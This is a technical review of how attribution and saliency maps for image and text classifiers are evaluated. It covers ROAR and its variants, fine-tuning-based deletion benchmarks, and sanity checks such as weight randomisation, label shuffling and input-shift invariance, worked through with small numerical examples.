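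A neural network can add the two copies together, and then the random ranking no longer scores best. Hooker and colleagues therefore consider ROAR valid for any model in which all features can contribute to a prediction. Ordinary training partly supports this view, because gradient descent makes the same change to the weights of two identical inputs, so a network rarely ends up using one copy and ignoring the other. But redundant pixels in a photograph are similar rather than identical, and a model that can use a feature may still barely use it.

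### Two copies of one feature

A slightly larger example shows what goes wrong. The class $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first two features are both equal to $Y$, and the third is +1 or −1 at random. Suppose the original model is

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 0.5x_3$$

and predicts the class from the sign of $f$. It is always right. It uses $x_1$ heavily, $x_3$ a little (a habit that does no harm) and $x_2$ not at all, so a perfect explanation ranks the features $x_1, x_3, x_2$. The table compares this ranking with two wrong ones. Deleting a feature means setting it to zero.

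| Ranking | Correct for the original model? | ROAR: top two deleted (lower is better) | KAR: top one kept (higher is better) | Deletion test: top one deleted (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | Yes | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | No | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | No | 50% | 100% | 100% |

ROAR gives the perfect explanation the worst possible score, because the retrained model switches to $x_2$, and gives both wrong rankings the best possible score. KAR gives all three the maximum score, including the one that puts the unused copy first, since a new model can learn the class equally well from either copy. Only the deletion test, which never retrains the model, shows that the third ranking is wrong. It works here because zero is a harmless replacement value for this model, which is seldom true of a blanked-out photograph.

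### True to the model or true to the data

Whether the unused copy deserves any credit is an older dispute. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. The paper discusses Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory that reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages the changes over all possible orders.

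Shapley values require an assumption about the features not yet revealed. Interventional Shapley values treat these features as independent of the known ones. Observational Shapley values use the correlations in the data, so knowing $x_2$ also reveals $x_1$. For the input (1, 1, 1) in the example, the interventional values are (2, 0, 0.5). The observational values are (1, 1, 0.5), because whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is revealed first gets the whole 2, and each comes first in half of the orders. The interventional values produce the ranking with the worst ROAR score in the table, and the observational values produce the rankings with the best.

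Chen and colleagues show the same difference on health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. The observational value is misleading about the model's formula, but it could be useful to someone who wants to know whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

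Two further experiments gave opposite results. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average value. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the observational one, because changing a feature that the model does not use has no effect on its prediction. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. A biologist in that position uses the model only to learn about the disease.

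Chen and colleagues think that most explanations should be true to the model, but ROAR is closer to a test of whether they are true to the data. High accuracy after retraining under ROAR or KAR shows only that the remaining input is enough to identify the class, whether or not the original model used it. Low accuracy is more informative about the original model. Under ROAR, it means that the original used something in the deleted part, and under KAR, it means that the original needed something outside the part that was kept. Both conclusions apply to large sets of pixels, and neither confirms that the pixels within those sets are ranked correctly.

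### Recomputing the map after every removal

To fix the problem they admit with decision stumps, Hooker and colleagues suggest recomputing importance after each retraining, so that a copy of a removed feature moves up the ranking once the model starts to use it. They say their experiments were too large to do this, but also that the results show it is unnecessary for deep networks. They could not have checked that second claim without running the comparison.

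Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, did run it, on text. Their Recursive ROAR has four steps:

1. Compute the importance of every token (a word or part of a word) and replace the top 10 per cent with a blank marker.
2. Retrain the model on the altered text.
3. Compute importance again, using the retrained model.
4. Blank out another 10 per cent, leave the earlier blanks in place, and repeat.

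In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", ordinary ROAR may delete "great" and then "movie", and a retrained model can still recognise praise from "liked". Recursive ROAR computes a new explanation for the model retrained without "great". That model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful explanation ranks "liked" near the top and the next round deletes it. Madsen and colleagues also tested both versions on the 16-feature toy dataset from the original ROAR study, where the four informative features are redundant. With a linear model's weights as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the best possible order of removal and ordinary ROAR did not.

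They then evaluated four attribution methods on eight text datasets with two kinds of model. They scored each method by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random deletion, divided by the largest area possible. A score of 100 per cent means accuracy fell to its minimum at once, zero means the method did no better than random, and a negative score means it did worse. The recursive version of ROAR mattered most for hospital records used to detect diabetes, which average about 2,200 tokens and are highly repetitive. Ordinary ROAR could not show that the gradient was faithful on these records, whereas the recursive version gave it a score of about 57 per cent on one model and 58 per cent on the other.

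The results also varied widely with the model, and no method was best throughout. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored −13.9 per cent on an LSTM, an older kind of text network, and 56.7 per cent on RoBERTa, a transformer.

Recursive ROAR uses the original model only in the first round. Every later map explains a retrained model, and Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they measure faithfulness for an architecture, not for one trained model. In the three-feature example, recomputing the attributions after each round gives the correct explanation a perfect score, because $x_2$ becomes the top feature once $x_1$ is removed. But a method that wrongly ranks the unused $x_2$ first gets the same score, because it ranks $x_1$ first in the next round.

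The rounds have to run one after another, with new maps computed each time, which takes a long time for slow methods. For RoBERTa on a dataset of film reviews, the reported computing time was 10 minutes for the gradient and over two hours for Integrated Gradients. Steps of 10 per cent are also a compromise, because they can delete many useless tokens and still leave a redundant one. On one question-answering dataset, removing about 30 tokens by gradient ranking in a single step left accuracy at 65 per cent, but removing just ten one at a time left it at 30 per cent. The deletions can still create clues, as with the grey coat in the husky photographs. If "and" is deleted only from positive reviews, any remaining "and" signals a negative review.

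### Training only the last layer

Cai and colleagues proposed KAFT-C (Keep And Fine-Tune the Classification head), which keeps the top-ranked pixels, as KAR does, but trains only the last layer. They did this to save time, but freezing the earlier layers also keeps the test closer to the original model. Those layers still extract the patterns the original model learned, so the kept pixels should help only if the frozen layers respond to them.

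Retraining only the last layer can solve the problem of the unused copy. If the frozen layers don't respond to $x_2$, keeping $x_2$ alone gives the new last layer no useful information, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. But the frozen layers may encode $x_2$ even though the original last layer gave it no weight. The new last layer can then use it, and the wrong ranking again gets a perfect score.

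The saving in computation let Cai and colleagues test six methods on ImageNet. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, these are the accuracies for ResNet-50 and for Swin-T, a transformer that processes images:

| Ranking | ResNet-50 (76.13% on clean images) | Swin-T (81.47% on clean images) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.98 | 8.01 |
| Gradient | 13.06 | 7.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 18.08 | 27.32 |
| Gradient times input | 15.60 | 9.17 |
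| Integrated Gradients | 24.74 | 9.92 |
| Expected Gradients (averages over many baselines) | 22.10 | 19.38 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 35.61 | 42.92 |

On Swin-T, Integrated Gradients scores less than two points above random. It does somewhat better when fewer pixels are missing (52.03 per cent against 45.39 with half of them removed), but most of the lead it had on ResNet-50 is gone. Cai and colleagues offer two explanations. The model's output may stay flat along most of the path from the black image to the photograph, so the average consists mainly of uninformative gradients. Or the effects of different pixels may cancel out. For $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the two features are equal all along the straight path, so both gradients and both scores are zero, even though changing either feature alone would change the output.

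The cancellation theory fits the last two rows of the table, because both methods sample more than one straight path and both do much better on Swin-T. However, neither theory has been tested directly, and the benchmark may partly explain the results.

Freezing the layers brings back much of the problem that retraining was meant to remove, which is that a model trained on whole photographs performs poorly on damaged ones. With a random 90 per cent of the pixels missing, KAFT-C reaches 12.98 per cent accuracy on ResNet-50, compared with about 63.5 per cent for full retraining. Even with only 10 per cent missing, accuracy falls from 76.13 to 60.92 per cent, whereas full retraining lost about four points. The setups are not identical, but the gap is too large for small differences to explain. A KAFT-C score therefore reflects both the value of the kept pixels and how much the particular pattern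 of missing pixels disrupts the frozen layers.

### Fine-tuning once on random masks

The next repair trains the model on damaged images before the test begins. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the original model once on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the whole, then uses this one model to test every attribution method. The training masks don't depend on any explanation, so the model cannot learn to infer the class from the shape of a mask.

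The test never removes more than the model has practised on. If $s$ is the number of top-ranked features under test and $n$ the total number of features, the share of the top group that the test deletes is

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the share that the researchers would otherwise choose. Take an image of 1,000 pixels with $\beta$ = 0.1 and $\alpha_0$ = 0.5. For the top 500 pixels, the test would normally delete 250, but the limit is 100, so it deletes a random fifth of the group. The score is the average drop in accuracy over such random deletions. A second score applies the same procedure to the lower-ranked pixels, where a small drop is better.

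To check the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues took an explanation that they assumed to be good and made five worse versions by mixing in more and more noise. A sound benchmark should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. The table gives the rank correlation with that order when the test removes top-ranked pixels, with 1 as a perfect result (the signs are reversed from the original, where −1 was perfect):

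| Dataset and explanation | Deletion test | ROAR | Random partial deletion, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranks the six versions of Grad-CAM in almost the reverse of the correct order. Zheng and colleagues blame mask leakage and possibly training that failed to converge. The result is still odd, because Song and colleagues found that ROAR favours compact masks, and noise should break up Grad-CAM's compact masks. Leakage may have had a stronger effect than compactness here.

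Most of F-Fidelity's advantage comes from deleting only a random part of the top group. Fine-tuning made a difference in just one of the four rows. When the top-ranked pixels were kept instead of removed, every benchmark in the table recovered the order perfectly, which supports KAR. On two text datasets, an ordinary deletion test did about as well as F-Fidelity.

This check assumes that noise makes an explanation less faithful. That is true only if the original explanation was better than random, which is what a benchmark is supposed to test.

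F-Fidelity needs only one round of fine-tuning for all methods, so it takes far less compute than ROAR. However, the fine-tuned model may no longer work as it did before. In the three-feature example, fine-tuning on inputs with $x_1$ missing teaches the model to use $x_2$, because that is the only way to predict correctly on those inputs. A map would then score better for highlighting $x_2$, which the original model never used. The limit on deletions also makes redundancy harder to detect, since a few random deletions usually leave some copy of the information in place.

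### Deleting one patch at a time

The in-domain single-deletion score, from Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, asks the least of the fine-tuned model. The researchers divide each photograph into 16 patches, blank out one patch at a time and record how far the class score falls. They also add up the attribution scores within each patch. The result is the rank correlation between the two lists, averaged over $N$ images:

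$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big(\text{attribution in each patch},\ \text{fall in class score for each patch}\big)$$

To make blank patches familiar, they fine-tuned the model on images, half of which had one random patch missing. Each patch was therefore absent from only about 3 per cent of the training images, which puts much less pressure on the model to change than heavy masking would. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours, and they then used the same model to test every method.

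Among methods that work on any network, Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline scored highest on ResNet-50, at 0.255. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, ordinary Integrated Gradients 0.196 and the unsigned gradient 0.127. SmoothGrad-Squared applied to Integrated Gradients, which had beaten random deletion by a wide margin on ROAR, scored only 0.075. Taking absolute values roughly halved the score of the best method. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign of a score matters more for small deletions and its size more for large ones. On a vision transformer, the noise-baseline version tied for first place, so Integrated Gradients does not fail on every transformer. However, the network, the baseline and the test all differ from those in the Swin-T experiment.

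The test allows scores well above the low ceiling of about 0.25. BagNet-33, which classifies images from small local patches, scored 0.797 with its own explanations. However, its design suits a test that treats patches separately. An ordinary network combines information from across the image, so the effect of removing one patch is only part of what needs explaining.

The main drawback of this repair is that the reference for each image is itself an attribution map, made by Occlusion with large patches, so a method scores well by agreeing with Occlusion. If a model can recognise a bird from either its head or its wing, deleting only one may barely change the class score, so both patches look unimportant. The test also ignores the order of pixels within a patch. Smaller patches would help, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

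Hesse and colleagues gave more evidence than the other researchers that fine-tuning changed the model little. Fine-tuning changed the probability that ResNet-50 gave to the correct class by 0.049 on average, while ResNet-50 and VGG-16, another image classifier, differed by 0.133. Grad-CAM maps differed by an average of 0.047 before and after fine-tuning, and by 0.193 between the two networks. Accuracy rose from 76.12 to 76.92 per cent. The images that most strongly activated a few randomly chosen parts of the network also stayed largely the same.

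When Hesse and colleagues deleted whichever patch did the most damage, the original ResNet-50 was right 41.94 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned one 53.97 per cent. They take this as a sign that blank patches no longer confuse the model. It could also mean that the model has learned to fall back on other patches, which would change the behaviour that the maps are supposed to explain. A different architecture is also a lenient standard for judging how close the fine-tuned network stays to the original. Hesse and colleagues did not compare the fine-tuned network with a second ResNet-50 trained from scratch, so their figures do not show how much closer it stays to the original than a fully retrained model would.

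## What do behavioural consistency tests check?

Behavioural consistency tests check whether an attribution map responds correctly to a chosen change. A researcher picks a change that must either alter a faithful explanation or leave it unaltered, makes the change, and compares the maps from before and after. The researcher needs to know only whether the map should differ, so the test doesn't require a known correct map. It also doesn't require a retrained model in place of the original, because it doesn't measure accuracy on damaged images.

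Adebayo and colleagues explain these tests using invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave a method's map the same. Every method has some, but a method is unsuitable for a task if one of its invariances conflicts with what the task requires. For example, a developer looking for a fault in a model's weights cannot use a map that stays the same whatever the weights are. Passing such a test rules out only one fault in the method, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the first two tests in the table necessary but not sufficient.

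| Change | What a faithful map should do |
|---|---|
| Replace the learned weights with random ones | Change |
| Train the model on shuffled labels | Change |
| Explain a different class | Change |
| Shift every input by a constant and cancel the shift inside the model | Stay the same |
| Rebuild the model so that it computes the same function in another way | Stay the same |
| Alter the image too slightly for a person to notice | Stay about the same (disputed) |

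### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A trained network differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights, which hold everything it has learned. The parameter randomisation test destroys the weights in stages:

1. Compute an attribution map for each test image with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
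3. Compute the maps again and measure how similar they are to the originals.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no learned weights remain.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the result of each stage as

$$\hat q_l = \rho(e, \hat e_l), \qquad l = L, L-1, \dots, 1$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat e_l$ is the map after randomising every layer from the top layer $L$ down to layer $l$, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure. The faster the similarity falls, the better the method does (later studies dispute this reading, along with the order of the layers and the choice of measure).

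Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also ran a version that randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained, which shows whether a method depends more on the upper or lower layers.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet, randomising its layers in 17 blocks. It also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one not, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Drawing the random weights from a bell-shaped or a uniform distribution made no difference to the results.

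"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measures the similarity between two attribution maps in four ways. Two are rank correlations, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. The other two compare the maps as pictures. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares them through a small sliding window, here 5 pixels wide, and checks whether the average level, contrast and pattern match. The last measure is the correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels. These gradients are changes in brightness across the map, not gradients of the class score.

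The last two measures suit natural images, so the researchers used them only on ImageNet. To see what a low value looks like, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

### What changed and what did not

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. The Guided Backprop maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, whether the researchers randomised all the learned weights or any single layer. Guided Grad-CAM failed in the same way. It multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map, pixel by pixel, so its fine detail comes from Guided Backprop.

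Adebayo and colleagues took a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray and computed a Guided Backprop map for one image. They then replaced all the network's weights with random ones and computed the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so the first would have given a doctor no information about what the network had learned.

Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut than the paper's summary suggests. On Inception v3, the structural similarity between its maps before and after randomisation stayed among the highest of the methods tested, close to that of the two guided methods. The measure may partly explain this, because Grad-CAM maps are so coarse that a window 5 pixels wide covers a nearly flat patch in both maps.

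The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were the hardest to interpret, because the similarity measures disagreed. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. Structural similarity, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values all reflected this resemblance. But the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. On that measure, the two methods' curves coincide with the curve for the plain gradient, which passes the test.

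Whether Integrated Gradients passes therefore depends on whether one looks at the map or at the signs of its scores. A person who looks at the maps would probably conclude that the network still recognises the bird, even though the signs no longer show which pixels count for and against the class.

### Why the bird stays visible

Both methods multiply something by the image (or by its difference from a baseline), so the image is partly visible in the map. To isolate this effect, Adebayo and colleagues removed the network. They multiplied an image separately by two sets of random numbers and compared the products. The structure of the image dominated the results, especially when most of the image was black.

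Two unrelated sets of random numbers can become strongly correlated when each is multiplied by the same image and the signs are ignored. Suppose 80 per cent of the image's pixels are black, with the value 0, the rest are white, with the value 1, and the random numbers are equally likely to be positive or negative. Every black pixel then scores 0 in both products, and every white pixel scores something else. If the signs are ignored, all the white pixels rank above all the black ones in both maps, and the rank correlation is about 0.98. With the signs kept, it is 0. If only half the pixels are black, the correlation of absolute values is still about 0.86, but it falls to 0 when every pixel is white.

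The comparison with noise is therefore too lenient for these methods, because it suggests that unrelated maps have a similarity of about zero, while two products that share only the photograph can reach 0.98. A high value shows only that this measure can hardly detect a response on such images, not that Integrated Gradients ignores the network.

Multiplying by the image isn't the only way for its outlines to appear in a map. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU, and a final step that adds up the outputs at all positions. Let $w_d$ be the weight that the filter gives to the pixel at offset $d$ from its centre, and let $a_q$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $q$ is active and 0 if it is not. The gradient at pixel $p$ is then a sum over the filter's nine offsets:

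$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p-d}$$

The gradient depends on the image only through the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs around the pixel. This pattern is the same throughout a flat region, so every pixel there gets the same score, but the pattern changes at an edge.

The same thing happens in one dimension. Take a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, which continues unchanged on both sides, and a filter with the arbitrary weights (−2, 1, 0.5) for the left, centre and right pixel. On the flat stretches the filter's output is negative, so the ReLU is inactive. It is active only at the two pixels on either side of the jump. The gradients of the six pixels are

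$$0,\; -2,\; -1,\; 1.5,\; 0.5,\; 0$$

This untrained filter produces a map that highlights the edge. Different weights would give different scores, but the scores would still change only near the jump. A map's scores can therefore depend on the weights while the map looks much the same to a person. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the same principle applies to networks with many layers.

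### Why Guided Backprop hardly responds

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a convolutional network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, the Guided Backprop map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain. The plain gradient of the same network is random noise.

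The proof uses the fact that a random filter is active on a patch of the image when its weights match the patch at least slightly, so the average of all the active filters looks like the patch. Guided Backprop discards negative signals during the backward pass, so it adds up the active filters with positive coefficients only, and the sum recreates the patch. The ordinary gradient adds some of the filters and subtracts others, so the resemblance cancels out.

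For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires roughly a thousand filters at most, which is a realistic number. Their result also holds approximately for deeper random networks. Trained weights are not random in this way, so the theory does not directly cover the network that a developer wants to explain. But it does explain the similarity found when the test uses random weights.

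Their theory also predicts that Guided Backprop should fail a test that changes the class instead of the weights. They checked this with a photograph of a tabby cat and a trained VGG-16. When they switched the class being explained to another one chosen at random, the gradient map changed greatly, but the Guided Backprop map stayed almost the same. A map that is the same for "tabby" and for an unrelated class cannot show why the model preferred one to the other.

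*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traces this kind of failure to the altered backward pass. Methods that use the true gradient or treat the model as a black box do not fail in this way, though they may have other faults.

### When similarity measures disagree

The measures disagree about more than the sign. *qZACH-ViT*, a July 2026 paper, describes an image transformer that produces its own importance map. After full randomisation, the map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers. But the rank correlation across image patches was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance.

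Cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values because all the scores are similar in size. The maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the three pixels in opposite order.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, a method that passes positive and negative contributions back separately. Rank correlation and HOG stayed near 1, which indicates almost no response, but structural similarity fell to about 0.45–0.56, which looks like a substantial response.

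A test's result can depend on how it treats the sign of the scores. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports a version of the test that randomises ten layers chosen at random and defines the change in a map as one minus the absolute value of the correlation. A correlation of −1 is therefore treated like a correlation of 1, so a map counts as unchanged even if all its scores have switched sign and all the evidence for the class has become evidence against it.

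### Training on shuffled labels

The label randomisation test leaves the training procedure alone and destroys the meaning of the data. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation is the same for a model trained on these as for one trained on the real diagnoses, it cannot have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses. The test has four steps:

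1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may now carry the label 2.
2. Train a network of the same design on them until it gets more than 95 per cent of the training images "right".
3. Compute maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels.
4. Compare the two sets of maps.

The shuffled labels follow no rule, so the network can reach 95 per cent only by memorising the training images one by one. On new images it does no better than guessing. The high threshold ensures that the network has learned something. The label test can therefore catch a method that merely responds to features that any training produces, whatever the labels. Such a method could pass the parameter test, which uses a network that has learned nothing for comparison.

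Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on the small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The Grad-CAM maps also changed and broke up into more disconnected pieces. The Guided Backprop maps changed visibly this time, but the map for a handwritten 0 still gave positive scores to most of the strokes, so a viewer could easily accept it as a sensible explanation.

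As before, many of the scores from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed sign, but the digit was still clearly recognisable in the map. MNIST's black background is the worst case for these methods, as in the example with 80 per cent black pixels. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network has learned only nonsense.

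The two sets of maps would differ somewhat even without shuffling, because two networks trained on the same true labels from different starting weights will not have identical maps. The similarity between those two networks' maps would be a better standard for judging how much change counts as a response to shuffling.

### Shifting the input

The tests so far look for a response. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, test for the lack of one. They add a constant to every input and adjust the network so that the constant has no effect. A network's first layer multiplies the input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a number called the bias, $b_1$. If the new input is $x + m$, a new bias cancels the shift:

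$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \cdot (x + m) + b_2 = w \cdot x + b_1$$

Everything after this point in the network, including the output, stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanation should also stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

The two-pixel model $f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2$ shows how a method can fail. It gives the image (4, 1) a score of 5. Adding 10 to both pixels makes the sum $w \cdot m$ equal to 20 − 30 = −10, so the bias has to rise from 0 to 10 to keep the score at 5.

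| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (4, 1) | (14, 11) |
| Score | 8 − 3 = 5 | 28 − 33 + 10 = 5 |
| Gradient | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |
| Gradient times input | (8, −3) | (28, −33) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (8, −3) | (28, −33) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (8, −3) | (8, −3) |

The model's output for every picture is the same as before, but gradient times input now gives pixel 2 the larger absolute score. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros has the same problem. A black baseline avoids it because black was (0, 0) in the old coding and is (10, 10) in the new one, so the difference between image and baseline does not change.

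Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both classified 98.3 per cent of images correctly. The gradient and Guided Backprop produced identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input produced different ones. In the second coding, a fully white pixel has the value 0, so gradient times input always gives the brightest parts of the digit a score of zero. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it was averaging.

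A black baseline protects only against a uniform shift. When the researchers added a picture of a checkerboard instead of a single number, Integrated Gradients failed with every baseline they tried. They could even choose what the map would show. Gradient times input is the product of the gradient and the image, so to get a map $\hat s$ for a particular image they needed the shift

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial f / \partial x} - x$$

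with the division done pixel by pixel. They used a hand-drawn cat as $\hat s$ and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. A cat then appeared in the map of a handwritten digit, both for gradient times input and for Integrated Gradients.

It is debatable whether this is a fault of the methods. Gradient times input measures contributions relative to zero, and the shift changes which colour zero stands for, so one could argue that the attributions should change too. Kindermans and colleagues concede that normalising the data before computing the map would have undone the shifts they used, though not every possible shift. In practice, the map could still mislead people, because few who look at a heatmap know how the developer coded the pixels.

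Like the gradient, Guided Backprop passes this test because its map depends on the weights and on which ReLUs are active, and the shift changes neither. It therefore does better here than Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, although it did worst on the randomisation tests.

### Same function, different network

Implementation invariance, an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, requires a method to give identical maps for two networks that produce the same output for every input. They give this pair:

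$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0. At $x = (3, 1)$ both outputs are 1, and Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT, which works layer by layer to divide up the change from a baseline, gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ but (2, −1) for $g$, so it fails the test, as does Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. Any method that uses only true gradients passes, because a gradient depends on the function and not on how a network computes it. This does not conflict with the parameter randomisation test, because randomising the weights also changes the function.

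### Tiny changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested whether maps stay the same when the image changes in ways a person cannot see. They made each pixel of 512 ImageNet photographs randomly brighter or darker by 8 levels out of 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Changes designed to disrupt the map altered it more, and in one case moved the highlights from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disrupt.

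The network, rather than the attribution method, may cause a failure here. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that this sensitivity changes abruptly between them. A method can also easily be stable without being faithful, as an edge detector is stable but ignores the model. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports the largest change in the map under small changes to the input for several methods on ResNet-50: about 1.4 for the gradient, 1.2 for Integrated Gradients, 0.7 for SmoothGrad and 0.3 for Grad-CAM. This order could simply reflect how smooth the maps are.

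### What the tests cost

Most of these tests require no training. For Inception v3, cascading randomisation requires 18 maps per image, one from the trained network and one after each of the 17 blocks is randomised. A sample of 200 photographs requires 3,600 maps, which take 1.35 million gradient calculations with SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients. ROAR needs roughly 500 million before its 25 training runs start.

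Refinements can increase or reduce the computation that the randomisation test needs. Hedström and colleagues propose one variant that averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, which multiplies the computation by 50. Another compares only the original network with the fully randomised one, so it needs two maps per image. It measures how much the map's complexity rises and does not need a similarity measure.

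Only the label test requires training, because it needs a network fitted to shuffled labels. The same network can be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR has to train new models for each. The input-shift test needs only new biases in the first layer. Testing stability with random noise requires one extra attribution map per noisy image, while the changes that Ghorbani and colleagues designed took 300 optimisation steps per photograph.

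## What does passing or failing a behavioural test prove?

A method can pass nearly all of these tests without explaining anything. Suppose it takes the model's weights and the name of the class as the seed (the starting value) for a random number generator, and returns the resulting noise as its attribution map. Changing the weights changes the noise completely. For a 28 by 28 image, the rank correlation between the old and new maps will nearly always be within 0.1 of zero, which is an ideal result on the parameter randomisation test.

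Training a network on shuffled labels changes its weights and therefore the seed. Choosing a different class also changes the seed, so the method passes both of those tests as well. It ignores the image, so small changes to the image do not affect the map. It also passes the input-shift test if the seed leaves out the biases. The method would fail a test that rebuilds the model to compute the same function in another way, but it would pass that test too if the generator were seeded with the model's scores on a fixed set of images instead of its weights.

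Passing a behavioural test shows only that the attribution map depends on whatever the researcher changed. A map can depend entirely on the model and still contain no information about which pixels mattered.

### Why noise helps

Real attribution maps contain noise too. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies so erratically that its statistics resemble those of random noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that this improves a method's result on the randomisation test. Structural similarity compares a patch of map $A$ with the same patch of map $B$ as follows:

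$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2ab + c}{a^2 + b^2 + c}\times\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + k}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + k}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the mean scores of the two patches, var is the variance within a patch, cov is the covariance between the two patches, and $c$ and $k$ are small constants. If the means and variances are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the absolute value is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for two unrelated patches of noise. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between normalised maps.

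For example, suppose a method's maps before and after weight randomisation have a Pearson correlation of 0.6. Adding independent noise to both, with the same variance as the maps, halves the correlation to 0.3. Noise with nine times that variance lowers it to 0.06. The method now seems far more sensitive to the model's weights, although the only change is the added noise.

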